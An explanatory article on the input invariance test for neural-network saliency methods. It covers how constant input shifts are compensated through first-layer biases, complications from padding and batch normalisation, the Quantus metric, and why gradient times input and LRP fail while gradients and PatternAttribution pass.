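# Input invariance: testing saliency methods with a constant shift of the input

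## What do saliency methods compute?

A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much that part mattered to one prediction of a machine learning model, usually a neural network. If a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the method returns a number for every pixel, and software draws these numbers as a heatmap. The vector of scores is called an attribution. Developers use attributions to debug models. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) also describe a medical use, in which a doctor could see which part of a scan led a network to its result.

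Input invariance is the requirement that a saliency method mirror the model's own sensitivity to a transformation of the input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They tested it by adding one constant vector to every input and adjusting the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Several well-known methods still returned different scores because of the formulas they use.

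### The network and its score

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products, together with a fixed number called the bias. For a neuron in the first layer, with input vector x, weight vector w and bias b, the sum is

z = w·x + b

The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to z. In most of the networks discussed here, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive z unchanged and replaces a negative z with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and saliency methods work on the trained network.

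An image classifier produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Below, f(x) is the score that the saliency method has to explain, usually the one before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the score before the softmax to generate images that maximise a class, because a fall in the other classes' scores can be enough to raise that class's probability.

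A single neuron with weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5 is enough to compare the methods. For the input (3, 1), z = 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so f(x) = 5.5.

### Gradients and their refinements

The oldest and simplest of these methods is the gradient of the score with respect to the input:

s = ∇f(x)

Each entry in the gradient is a partial derivative, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivated using the gradient with a linear model, whose score is w·x + b and where the size of a weight indicates how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. The small neuron's gradient is (2, −1) for every input that keeps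 z positive.

Gradient times input brings the feature values back in:

s = x ⊙ ∇f(x)

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication. The idea again comes from linear models, where a feature's weight times its value is a natural measure of its contribution to the total. The neuron's two inputs now score (6, −1).

Both formulas use the gradient at only one point, which can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a single input x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods score x as irrelevant, even though raising it from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. This problem is usually called saturation.

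Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. The user picks a second input x₀, the reference point, and the method follows the straight line from x₀ to x:

s = (x − x₀) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the actual input. In the saturated example with x₀ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, typically 20 to 300.

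SmoothGrad addresses a different defect, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that partial derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they averaged the gradient over N copies of the input, each with its own random Gaussian noise εₙ:

s = (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(x + εₙ)

The same averaging works around other saliency methods too, with their scores in place of the gradient.

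### Passing relevance backwards

Another family of methods starts from the output score and distributes it backward through the layers to the input. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) called the distributed quantity relevance and the method layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The output neuron starts with relevance f(x), which a propagation rule divides among the neurons that feed it. The rule then divides each of those neurons' relevance among the neurons below, and so on down to the input. A neuron that feeds several others receives a share from each, and the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

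In the basic rule, each share is proportional to what the input added to the neuron's sum. If a neuron holds relevance r and receives the inputs x with weights w, its inputs get

s = r · (w ⊙ x) / (w·x)

For the small neuron, r is 5.5 and w·x is 5, so the shares are 5.5 × 6/5 = 6.6 and 5.5 × (−1/5) = −1.1. Gradient times input gives (6, −1) instead. The results differ because this version of the rule also spreads the bias of 0.5 over the two inputs. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by its constraints, so many different rules count as LRP.

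Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is a way to derive such rules. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, expand around a root point x₀, an input at which the function is zero. Near such a point,

f(x) ≈ ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)

and the product splits into one term per feature. If f detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky untouched. Finding one for a whole network takes a slow search that may not succeed. DTD therefore expands the network neuron by neuron, with a root point for each. In the notation that Kindermans and colleagues use, a step then reads

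s = r · (w ⊙ (x − x₀)) / (w·x)

where x is the vector of inputs to that neuron. Setting x₀ to zero gives back the basic LRP rule, and other root points lead to other rules.

### Three groups of methods

Kindermans and colleagues sort saliency methods into gradients, signal methods and attribution methods. Gradients measure how the score responds to small changes in the input. Signal methods look for the pattern in the input that excites the neurons. Attribution methods divide the value of the output among the features. This group includes gradient times input, IG, LRP and DTD, though "attribution" is also used more broadly for the scores from any saliency method. SmoothGrad can be applied to a method from any of the groups.

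The signal methods go back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show which input stimuli excite a given part of a network. Guided backpropagation, a variant from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), computes the gradient as usual but sets a unit to zero if its activation was negative in the forward pass or its value is negative in the backward pass. PatternNet also resembles a gradient computation, but it replaces the network's weights in the backward pass with directions estimated from the data.

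*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt et al., 2017), which introduced PatternNet, uses a two-feature example to show why the groups can disagree about even a linear model. The first feature is the sum of a quantity y and a disturbance unrelated to y. The second feature is the disturbance alone. A linear model recovers y by subtracting the second feature from the first, so its weights, and therefore its gradient, are (1, −1). The gradient has the same magnitude for both features, which correctly describes how the model uses them. But the second feature carries no information about y, and the model needs it only to cancel the disturbance. The signal lies entirely along the first feature, so an attribution that divides y according to the signal gives the second feature zero.

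### Why researchers turned to required properties

Nobody has correct pixel scores to check a heatmap against, because producing them would require full knowledge of how the network reaches its decision. People use saliency methods because they lack that knowledge. When a gradient map highlights scattered pixels that look meaningless, the method may be producing noise, or the network may be relying on those pixels. Smilkov and colleagues point out that one cannot tell in advance which it is.

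Saliency methods can be checked indirectly, but each check has a confounder. One can alter the pixels a method ranks highest and see how far the network's score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered images look like nothing in the training data. One can also measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. But a network may well recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf underneath, and this check penalises a method for highlighting the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a fault in the method from a fault in the model or an artefact of the altered data.

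Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still write that there is no ground-truth attribution. They describe a partial substitute from text classification, in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether a saliency method ranks the planted words near the top. This provides a ground truth for the planted words, but not for anything else the model has learned. Saliency methods also often disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

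Researchers therefore began to state properties, often called axioms, that any acceptable method should have. They can prove or disprove that a formula has such a property without correct heatmaps to compare against. Completeness and implementation invariance are the axioms that matter most for what follows.

Completeness requires the scores to add up. For IG,

Σᵢ sᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀)

so the attribution accounts for the whole change in score between the reference point and the input. LRP and DTD aim at a total of f(x) itself, and the two versions agree when the score at the reference point is zero. On the small neuron, IG with x₀ = (0, 0) gives (6, −1). These sum to 5, which is 5.5 minus the 0.5 that the neuron outputs at zero. Completeness is useful when the score has a meaning as a number, such as an insurance premium, but it is a weak condition on its own. Montavon and colleagues note that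 a method could assign the entire score to the first pixel of every image and still satisfy it.

Implementation invariance requires two networks with equal outputs for all inputs to receive identical attributions, even if their internals differ. Networks often have more parameters than they need, so training can produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for explanations to depend on which weights training produced. Gradients meet the requirement because they depend only on the function, and IG meets it because it is computed from gradients. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP does not meet it in general. LRP replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule, so its attributions can change with the network's intermediate steps. The requirement does not apply to the constant-shift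 test, because the second network expects shifted inputs and so computes a different function. Kindermans and colleagues proposed input invariance as an additional axiom.

### The reference point

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. A commuter may ask why the train took fifty minutes. A signal failure explains why it took longer than the usual forty, and avoiding traffic explains why it was faster than the ninety-minute bus. Both answers are right, though the journey is the same.

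A saliency method compares the input with a reference point, which IG calls the baseline and DTD the root point. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one on the grounds that people imagine a cause absent when they assign blame to it. To represent absence, they recommend a completely black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text.

The choice of reference point can change IG's attributions. Sarpong and Commey take the function f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. IG splits the credit evenly, (½, ½), when the reference point is (0, 0), but gives (0, 1) when it is (1, 0), since only the second feature then differs from the reference. Both attributions add up to the change in output, as completeness requires. IG satisfies completeness with any reference point, and implementation invariance as long as both networks use the same one, so neither property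 helps a user choose a reference point.

Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its point of comparison, x₀, because multiplying by x is the same as multiplying by x − 0. A pixel with the value zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If the image format stores black as 0, the map can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. If the format instead stored white as 0 and black as −1, the map could highlight the ball but not the background.

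## How can the input be shifted without changing the network's output?

A developer can encode a greyscale image with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. Both encodings represent the same picture, and subtracting 1 from every pixel turns the first into the second. Kindermans and colleagues used these encodings for MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits.

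A constant shift adds the same vector, m, to every input in the dataset. In the MNIST case, m is −1 at every pixel, so the shift is uniform. Kindermans and colleagues also tried patterned shifts, in which the values vary from pixel to pixel and can form a picture. They used one with a checkered box and one with a hand-drawn cat.

The usual preparation of colour photographs also includes a constant shift. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, a notebook that demonstrates a toolkit for evaluating saliency methods, uses photographs normalised with means of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue. Subtracting these means shifts each colour channel by its own constant. The normalisation then divides each channel by a standard deviation, which rescales the data rather than shifting it.

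A network trained on one coding usually gives wrong scores on the other. Changing only the first layer's biases corrects this.

### Cancelling the shift in the first layer

Call the trained network Network 1 and its function f₁. A neuron in its first layer computes

z = w·x + b₁

If the shifted input x + m arrives instead, the sum becomes w·x + w·m + b₁. The extra term w·m does not depend on x, so it is the same number for every image. Network 2 is a copy of Network 1 in which each first-layer bias has this number taken off:

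b₂ = b₁ − w·m

On the shifted input, the neuron in Network 2 then computes

w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + w·m + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁

which is z again. Each first-layer neuron has its own weights and therefore its own correction. Once all the first-layer sums agree, every later layer receives the same numbers in both networks, and the outputs agree as well:

f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) for every input x

This is an identity, so it holds for any image and any m, including images unlike the training data. It also holds for any nonlinearity and any arrangement of later layers, as long as the input enters the network only through the first layer. If a shortcut connection carries the raw pixels to a later layer, that layer needs its own correction.

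The gradients agree too. Writing the identity as f₂(x) = f₁(x − m) shows that Network 2's function is Network 1's function moved by m, and moving a function does not change its slopes. So

∇f₂(x + m) = ∇f₁(x)

The chain rule also shows that the two networks have the same input gradient. This gradient combines the first-layer weights with derivatives that depend only on the first-layer sums, and the weights and sums are identical in both networks.

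Kindermans and colleagues trained only Network 1 and constructed Network 2 from it. Both reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST. If they had instead trained a second network from scratch on the shifted images, it would probably have ended up with different weights, and a difference between two heatmaps could then have come from the weights rather than the shift.

### A two-pixel example

The smallest useful case is a network with one neuron and two pixels, x₁ and x₂:

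f₁(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The weights are (2, 1) and the bias b₁ is −1. The input to explain is (1, 0), a white pixel next to a black one. The weighted sum plus the bias is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1, and the gradient is (2, 1).

Now let m = (−1, −1), the change from the 0-to-1 coding to the −1-to-0 coding. The product w·m is −3, so b₂ = −1 + 3 = 2 and

f₂(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 2)

The shifted input is (0, −1). Network 2 computes 0 − 1 + 2 = 1, so its output is also 1, and its gradient is again (2, 1). The same agreement holds for all four black-and-white images:

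| Picture | Input to Network 1 | Input to Network 2 | Sum z in both | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, black | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| white, black | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| black, white | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| white, white | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The vector (0, 0) appears in both input columns, but it represents an all-black picture for Network 1 and an all-white one for Network 2. Any method that uses zero as a reference point therefore compares the input with black in Network 1 and with white in Network 2.

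A change in bias can also offset a shift that differs between components of the input. With m = (−1, 0.5), w·m is −1.5 and the new bias is 0.5. The input (1, 0) becomes (0, 0.5), and the sum is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as before.

### What input invariance requires

Write A(f, x) for the attribution that a saliency method returns for network f at input x. For a constant shift, the method satisfies input invariance if

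A(f₂, x + m) = A(f₁, x) for every input x

A saliency method must give each feature the same score in both networks. Ranking the pixels in the same order is not enough. In the two-pixel example, the method must give (0, −1) in Network 2 the same scores it gives (1, 0) in Network 1.

Kindermans and colleagues describe the model as invariant to the constant shift, which is true only after the bias correction. Without this correction, Network 1 computes 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 for the shifted input (0, −1) and outputs 0 instead of 1. An experiment that shifted the images without correcting the bias would measure how the explanation responds to a real change in the prediction, rather than to a shift that leaves the prediction unchanged.

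Some methods need more than a network and an input, and a fair comparison depends on how the rest is supplied. PatternNet estimates directions from data, so for Network 2 it should use the shifted dataset. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so the maps will differ slightly by chance unless both runs use the same noise. A method with a reference point needs a rule for choosing that point for each network, and the result can depend on the rule.

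Input invariance is easy to confuse with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that compute the same function. Networks 1 and 2 compute different functions. At the unshifted input (1, 0), Network 1 outputs 1 and Network 2 outputs 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. Their outputs are identical when Network 1 receives x and Network 2 receives x + m, but not when both receive x. Kindermans and colleagues blur this distinction when they explain that gradients pass the test because the two networks have "an identical f(x)".

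Neither implementation invariance nor input invariance implies the other, as two deliberately crude saliency methods show. The first ignores the network and returns the input as the attribution. It satisfies implementation invariance, because any two networks that compute the same function get the same scores for the same input. But it fails input invariance, because it returns (1, 0) for Network 1 and (0, −1) for Network 2. The second returns the neuron's weights. It gives (2, 1) for both networks, so it passes the constant-shift test. But it violates implementation invariance, because the network ½·ReLU(4x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) computes the same function as f₁ and would receive (4, 2).

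### Zero padding at the border

The derivation assumes that every first-layer neuron receives only shifted pixels and has its own bias. This is true of the network in the original experiment, which had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Each neuron in its first layer was connected to the whole image. But most image classifiers start with a convolutional layer.

A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It uses the same weights at every position and a single bias for each kernel, or output channel. At the edge of the image, part of the kernel extends past the border, so many networks surround the image with zeros, which is called zero padding. The layer adds these zeros after the input has been shifted, so the shift does not change them.

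If a 3×3 kernel has all nine weights equal to 1 and every image pixel is shifted by −1, the shift lowers the sum by 9 in the interior, where the kernel covers nine shifted pixels, so the bias has to rise by 9. At a corner, the kernel covers only four image pixels and five padded zeros, so the shift lowers the sum by 4, but the shared bias still raises it by 9.

| Kernel position | Image pixels covered | Effect of the shift | Effect of the new bias | Remaining error |
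|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 9 | −9 | +9 | 0 |
| Edge | 6 | −6 | +9 | +3 |
| Corner | 4 | −4 | +9 | +5 |

For other weights and a uniform shift of size c, the error is −c times the sum of the weights that lie over the padding, so it is zero only where those weights add up to zero. No single bias can correct the interior, the edges and the corners together, since each needs a different correction.

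Because of this error, the two networks process slightly different pictures. Zero padding puts a black frame around the image under the 0-to-1 coding, but a white frame under the −1-to-0 coding, where zero stands for white.

With a 3×3 kernel, the first-layer error affects only the outermost ring of positions, but later layers combine neighbouring positions and can spread it inwards. A trained network may also respond to its border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) describes convolutional filters that learn to recognise padding and pass information about the border's location through the network. A change at the border could therefore affect the output and the gradient.

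The simplest fix is to fill Network 2's input padding with the shift value, here −1, instead of 0. Every kernel position then covers nine shifted values, and one bias per channel cancels the shift exactly. Another fix is to keep Network 1 unchanged and add a layer before it that subtracts m from the input, so that the zero padding comes after the subtraction. This computes the right function, but a method that works layer by layer then needs a rule for the added layer. Padding deeper in the network doesn't need to change, because the inputs to those layers are already the same in both networks.

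### Patterned shifts and missing biases

A patterned shift is a problem for a convolution even away from the border. The correction needed at each position is the kernel's response to the part of the pattern beneath it, which changes as the kernel moves. Suppose that m is a checkerboard of single pixels alternating between 0 and 1, and that the nine weights are again all 1. When the kernel is centred on a 1, it covers five ones and the bias must fall by 5, but one pixel to the side it covers four ones and the bias must fall by 4.

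An exact Network 2 therefore needs a separate bias for every position. Running m through the first layer with the biases set to zero gives a map, and subtracting this map from the original biases gives the new ones. The map is also correct at the border if this run uses the layer's normal zero padding. A standard convolutional layer stores only one bias per output channel, so it must be modified to hold a bias for every position. Away from the border, one bias per output channel is still enough for a shift that is constant within each colour channel, such as subtracting the three ImageNet means.

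Some first layers have no bias to change. One example is ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, whose convolutional layers lack biases, as a user points out in the PyTorch forum thread *Replacing nn.Conv2d with standardized convolutions but keeping weight values*. In ResNet-18 a batch normalisation layer follows each convolution. When the trained network makes a prediction, this layer applies a fixed formula to each channel:

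γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance recorded during training, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because the layer already subtracts μ, replacing μ with μ + w·m also cancels the extra term from the shift. Adding a bias of −w·m to the convolution works equally well.

For example, the two-pixel network can be split into a neuron without a bias, z = 2x₁ + x₂, and a normalisation layer that only subtracts the mean, μ = 1. Shifting the input by (−1, −1) changes the mean to 1 − 3 = −2. The normalised sum is then 2x₁ + x₂ + 2, as in Network 2.

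A third option is to merge the convolution and normalisation layers before the test. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.fuse_conv_bn_weights* computes the merged weights and biases from the convolution's weights, its bias if there is one, and the normalisation layer's values. The ordinary correction then applies to the merged bias, using the merged weights.

Merging layers can change an explanation even though the network still computes the same function. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) notes that many explanation methods break implementation invariance because they lack defined rules for certain layers, such as batch normalisation. Anyone who merges layers should therefore do so in both networks, because comparing an unmerged Network 1 with a merged Network 2 would mix the effect of the shift with that of the merging.

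### Rounding

Even a correct construction may not give exactly equal numbers on a computer, because computers store decimals with limited precision. In double-precision arithmetic, subtracting 1 from 0.1 and then adding 1 gives 0.09999999999999998. The terms w·m and −w·m can leave similar rounding errors in the first-layer sums.

These rounding errors are normally far too small to see in a heatmap, but a test for exact equality will detect them. They can occasionally have a larger effect, because the gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. If a neuron's sum is almost exactly zero, a tiny rounding error can switch that neuron on or off in the gradient. A sensible comparison allows a small tolerance and reports the size of any difference, to distinguish rounding errors from a shift of −1 that appears in the attribution.

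### Running the test with Quantus

Researchers can use existing code to run the test. *Quantus* introduces an open-source Python toolkit of the same name with metrics for evaluating explanations. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, the developers added an input invariance metric in version 0.3.3. It works with PyTorch and TensorFlow models, on images, tables and time series.

According to its documentation, the Quantus metric follows the same steps as the original experiment. It adds a constant to the input, −1 by default, and adjusts the biases of a copy of the model to compensate. It then compares the two models' explanations and returns True for each input whose attribution is unchanged and False otherwise. The shift must be a single number, so the metric cannot reproduce the checkered-box or cat experiments or apply a different constant to each colour channel.

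A true-or-false result doesn't show how far apart two attributions are. Measuring the difference requires computing both maps and subtracting them. Two optional settings, both off by default, also affect the comparison. One takes absolute values, which would hide a change of sign, and the other normalises the scores, which can hide a change in their overall size. Both should stay off for a strict test of input invariance.

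In Quantus, the function that prepares the second model takes the shift value and the input shape, and its documented correction is b₂ = b₁ − w·m, the formula for a single neuron. The documentation gives no separate procedure for padded borders or for a first layer without a bias, and the metric's listed arguments include no numerical tolerance. The developers also caution on PyPI, the Python package index, that the original authors have not verified the toolkit's versions of their metrics.

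The last example in the tutorial notebook runs the metric on ResNet-18 with the method "Saliency", which uses plain gradients. Exact compensation leaves gradients unchanged, so every result should be True, but 19 are True and one is False. The False result must therefore come from the compensation or the comparison. Padding, the missing bias or rounding could have caused it, and the printed output does not show which. The output may also come from an older run, because the notebook loads 17 images but prints 20 results.

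Two checks can catch such problems before the user judges a saliency method. The first is to compare f₁(x) with f₂(x + m) for every class, not only the predicted one. The outputs should differ only by rounding error. The second is to run the test on plain gradients, which should also agree to within rounding error. If they don't, the two networks do not match, and another method's failure on the same pair is not yet evidence against that method.

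## Which methods passed the original experiment, and which failed?

Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and PatternNet produced identical heatmaps for Networks 1 and 2 in the original experiment, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition passed or failed depending on the reference point.

### The experiment

Kindermans and colleagues presented the work at a workshop at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, and Samek, Montavon and colleagues included it as a chapter in their book *Explainable AI* (2019). All the shift experiments use MNIST, whose digits are white on a black background.

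Network 1 was a multi-layer perceptron with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, each receiving all the outputs of the previous layer. Kindermans and colleagues also call it a convolutional network, but their description of the layers fits only a perceptron. A perceptron avoids the problems with padding and shared biases, so the bias correction is exact for both uniform and patterned shifts.

They trained Network 1 for 10 epochs, or passes through the training images. Its accuracy of 98.3% is below that of the best MNIST classifiers, but they say this does not significantly affect their findings. Their claim is supported by the algebra, since f₂(x + m) = f₁(x) holds even for a badly trained network.

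The original experiment compared the two networks' heatmaps by eye for each saliency method. A visual comparison can reveal that a digit has vanished from a heatmap, but it cannot distinguish an exact match from a very close one. For most of the methods, the formula shows whether the match is exact.

### The results

The table compares the results for the uniform shift of −1 and for the two patterned shifts, the checkered box and the cat. For the patterned shifts, Kindermans and colleagues showed heatmaps only for attribution methods, so the bracketed entries follow from the formulas.

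| Method | Uniform shift | Checkered box | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | (pass) | (pass) |
| Guided backpropagation | pass | (pass) | (pass) |
| PatternNet | pass | (pass, with the same patterns) | (pass, with the same patterns) |
| Gradient times input | fail | fail | fail |
| IG, zero reference point | fail | fail | fail |
| IG, black reference point | pass | fail | fail |
| DTD, zero root point (LRP) | fail | fail | fail |
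| DTD, PatternAttribution | pass | pass | pass |
| SmoothGrad | as the method it averages | (as the method it averages) | (as the method it averages) |

IG with a black reference point passes only when the shift is uniform. The black image is filled with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moves with a uniform shift but not with a patterned one. LRP fails because its root point stays at zero. PatternAttribution passes because it relies on directions learned from the data instead of the raw input.

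Five of the eight methods that Kindermans and colleagues tested without SmoothGrad passed the uniform shift, but later papers tend to emphasize the failures. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) lists the experiment among the critical limitations of attribution evaluation, as a demonstration that methods give different explanations under constant shifts. That is true of gradient times input and LRP, but not of the five methods that passed.

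### Why gradients and signal methods pass

The two networks have the same weights and, for matching inputs, compute the same sums in every layer. A saliency method therefore passes if its formula uses only those weights and sums. It can fail only if the formula also uses the input's raw values or the changed biases directly.

The gradient meets this condition, as shown earlier with the chain rule. Guided backpropagation also meets it, because the signs it checks at each ReLU are the same in both networks. In the two-pixel example, it gives (2, 1) for both.

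PatternNet also uses directions estimated from the data, called patterns. For a linear neuron with inputs x and output y, the PatternNet paper by Kindermans and colleagues derives the pattern

a = cov[x, y] / σ²

where σ² is the variance of y. Covariance depends on how far x and y depart from their averages. Adding m to every input moves the average of x by m as well, so the covariance and the pattern stay the same.

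For a neuron followed by a ReLU, the published formula is more delicate. It uses averages over only those inputs that make y positive, written E₊, and its numerator is

E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]

If x becomes x + m while y stays the same, this expression changes by m(E₊[y] − E[y]). This change is normally not zero, because the average of y over its positive values is higher than its overall average. Re-estimating the first-layer patterns from the shifted images with this formula would therefore give different patterns. Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] would remove this difference, and so would reusing Network 1's patterns in Network 2. Kindermans and colleagues attribute PatternNet's pass to the networks having identical weights and patterns, which is consistent with the patterns being reused.

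"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" also states that gradients and signal methods would not be input invariant if the two networks had different weights, even if the networks made identical predictions for every input. This is wrong for plain gradients, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. It can be right for guided backpropagation. For example, ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are equal, and both have a gradient of 1 at x = 1. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first version but 2 for the second, because it discards the negative value that reaches the subtracted neuron.

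A pass says nothing about such faults. Guided backpropagation is also among the methods that fail an unrelated test in *When Explanations Lie*.

### Why SmoothGrad behaves like the method it averages

SmoothGrad adds noise εₙ to the shifted image x + m, which gives x + m + εₙ. This equals the noisy original image, x + εₙ, shifted by m. If the underlying method is input invariant, it gives both noisy copies the same scores, so the averages are also the same.

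With gradient times input as the underlying method, each noisy copy contributes an extra m ⊙ ∇f₁(x + εₙ). The noise is different in every copy but m is the same, so averaging leaves

m ⊙ (1/N) Σₙ ∇f₁(x + εₙ)

In the heatmaps from Kindermans and colleagues, SmoothGrad passed or failed according to the method it was applied to. It passed the uniform shift test with gradients, signal methods, PatternAttribution and IG with a black reference point, and failed with gradient times input, LRP and IG with a zero reference point. With gradient times input, the error is the shift multiplied by the ordinary SmoothGrad map, so averaging over more noisy copies makes the error smoother but doesn't remove it.

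If SmoothGrad uses different random noise in the two runs, the maps will differ partly by chance. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, show that SmoothGrad converges to a weighted average of the gradient around the input as the number of noisy copies grows. This average is the same for both networks, so the chance difference shrinks with more copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

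The noise level, in pixel units, also has to be the same in both runs. Smilkov and colleagues express it as a fraction of the range between the largest and smallest input values, and recommend 10% to 20%. A uniform shift does not change this range, but a patterned shift can. If a pattern widens the range from 1 to 1.6 and the software recalculates the noise from the new range, Network 2 receives noise that is 60% larger. The maps could then differ even though the gradients are the same at every pair of matching points.

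### Why gradient times input fails

Gradient times input combines a quantity that the shift leaves alone with one that it changes. For Network 2,

(x + m) ⊙ ∇f₂(x + m) = x ⊙ ∇f₁(x) + m ⊙ ∇f₁(x)

The first term on the right is Network 1's attribution. The second is the error, which equals the gradient multiplied by the shift, so it is zero only at pixels where the shift or the gradient is zero.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (2, 1) and the shift is (−1, −1), so the error is (−2, −1). The white pixel's attribution falls from 2 in Network 1 to 0 in Network 2, and the black pixel's falls from 0 to −1, although the picture and the prediction are the same for both networks.

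On MNIST, the uniform shift changes which pixels can receive a score. When pixels are coded from 0 to 1, the attribution falls on the strokes of the digit, and a fully white pixel's score equals its gradient. When they are coded from −1 to 0, fully white pixels score zero, and each black background pixel scores minus its gradient. A viewer who saw only the first map could conclude that the network relies on the strokes, while one who saw only the second could conclude that it relies on the empty space around them.

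Neither conclusion follows, because the zeros come from the coding. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that multiplying by the input can make a map look sharper merely by copying edges from the photograph. The shift experiment demonstrates this copying, because anything added to the photograph also enters the map, weighted by the gradient.

### How credit moves between the input and the bias

The scores in the two-pixel example add up to 2 for Network 1 and −1 for Network 2, although both networks output 1. In each network, the bias accounts for the difference between the sum of the scores and the output.

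| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Sum over both pixels | 2 | −1 |
| Contribution of the bias | −1 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the output of any ReLU network divides in this way:

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + Σᵢ bᵢ ∂f/∂bᵢ

The first term is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. The second is a sum over all the biases in the network, with each bias multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it.

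The proof starts with a ReLU network that has no biases. Multiplying the input by any positive k multiplies every sum in the network by k, and therefore the output too, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k to 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x). The same argument covers a network with biases if we treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. These extra inputs contribute the second term.

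The decomposition shows where the credit goes in a network of any depth. Adding m to the input changes the first term by m·∇f₁(x). The compensation changes only the first-layer biases, and the bias of neuron k changes by −wₖ·m. Since a change in this bias has the same effect on the output as a change in the neuron's sum zₖ, the second term changes by

−Σₖ (∂f/∂zₖ)(wₖ·m) = −m·Σₖ (∂f/∂zₖ)wₖ = −m·∇f₁(x)

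The last step is the chain rule, which builds the input gradient from the first-layer weights. Any increase in the pixels' total contribution is therefore offset by an equal decrease in that of the first-layer biases, while the contributions of later layers' biases don't change. In the two-pixel example, m·∇f₁(x) is −3, so the pixels' total falls by 3 and the bias's contribution rises by 3.

The bias term can be large in a network used in practice. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, applied gradient times input to ResNet-50's classification of a photograph of a gazelle. The score for "gazelle" was 18.3, but the attributions to the input summed to only 1.12. The remaining 17.2, or about 94%, came from bias terms. These include the constants in the batch normalisation layers. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these constants are often much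 larger than the ordinary biases in practical networks.

But the 94% depends on how the input is coded as well as on ResNet-50 itself. Adding m to the photographs and compensating in the first layer would change the input's total from 1.12 to 1.12 + m·∇f₁(x), while the score would still be 18.3. With a suitable m, the input could account for the whole score.

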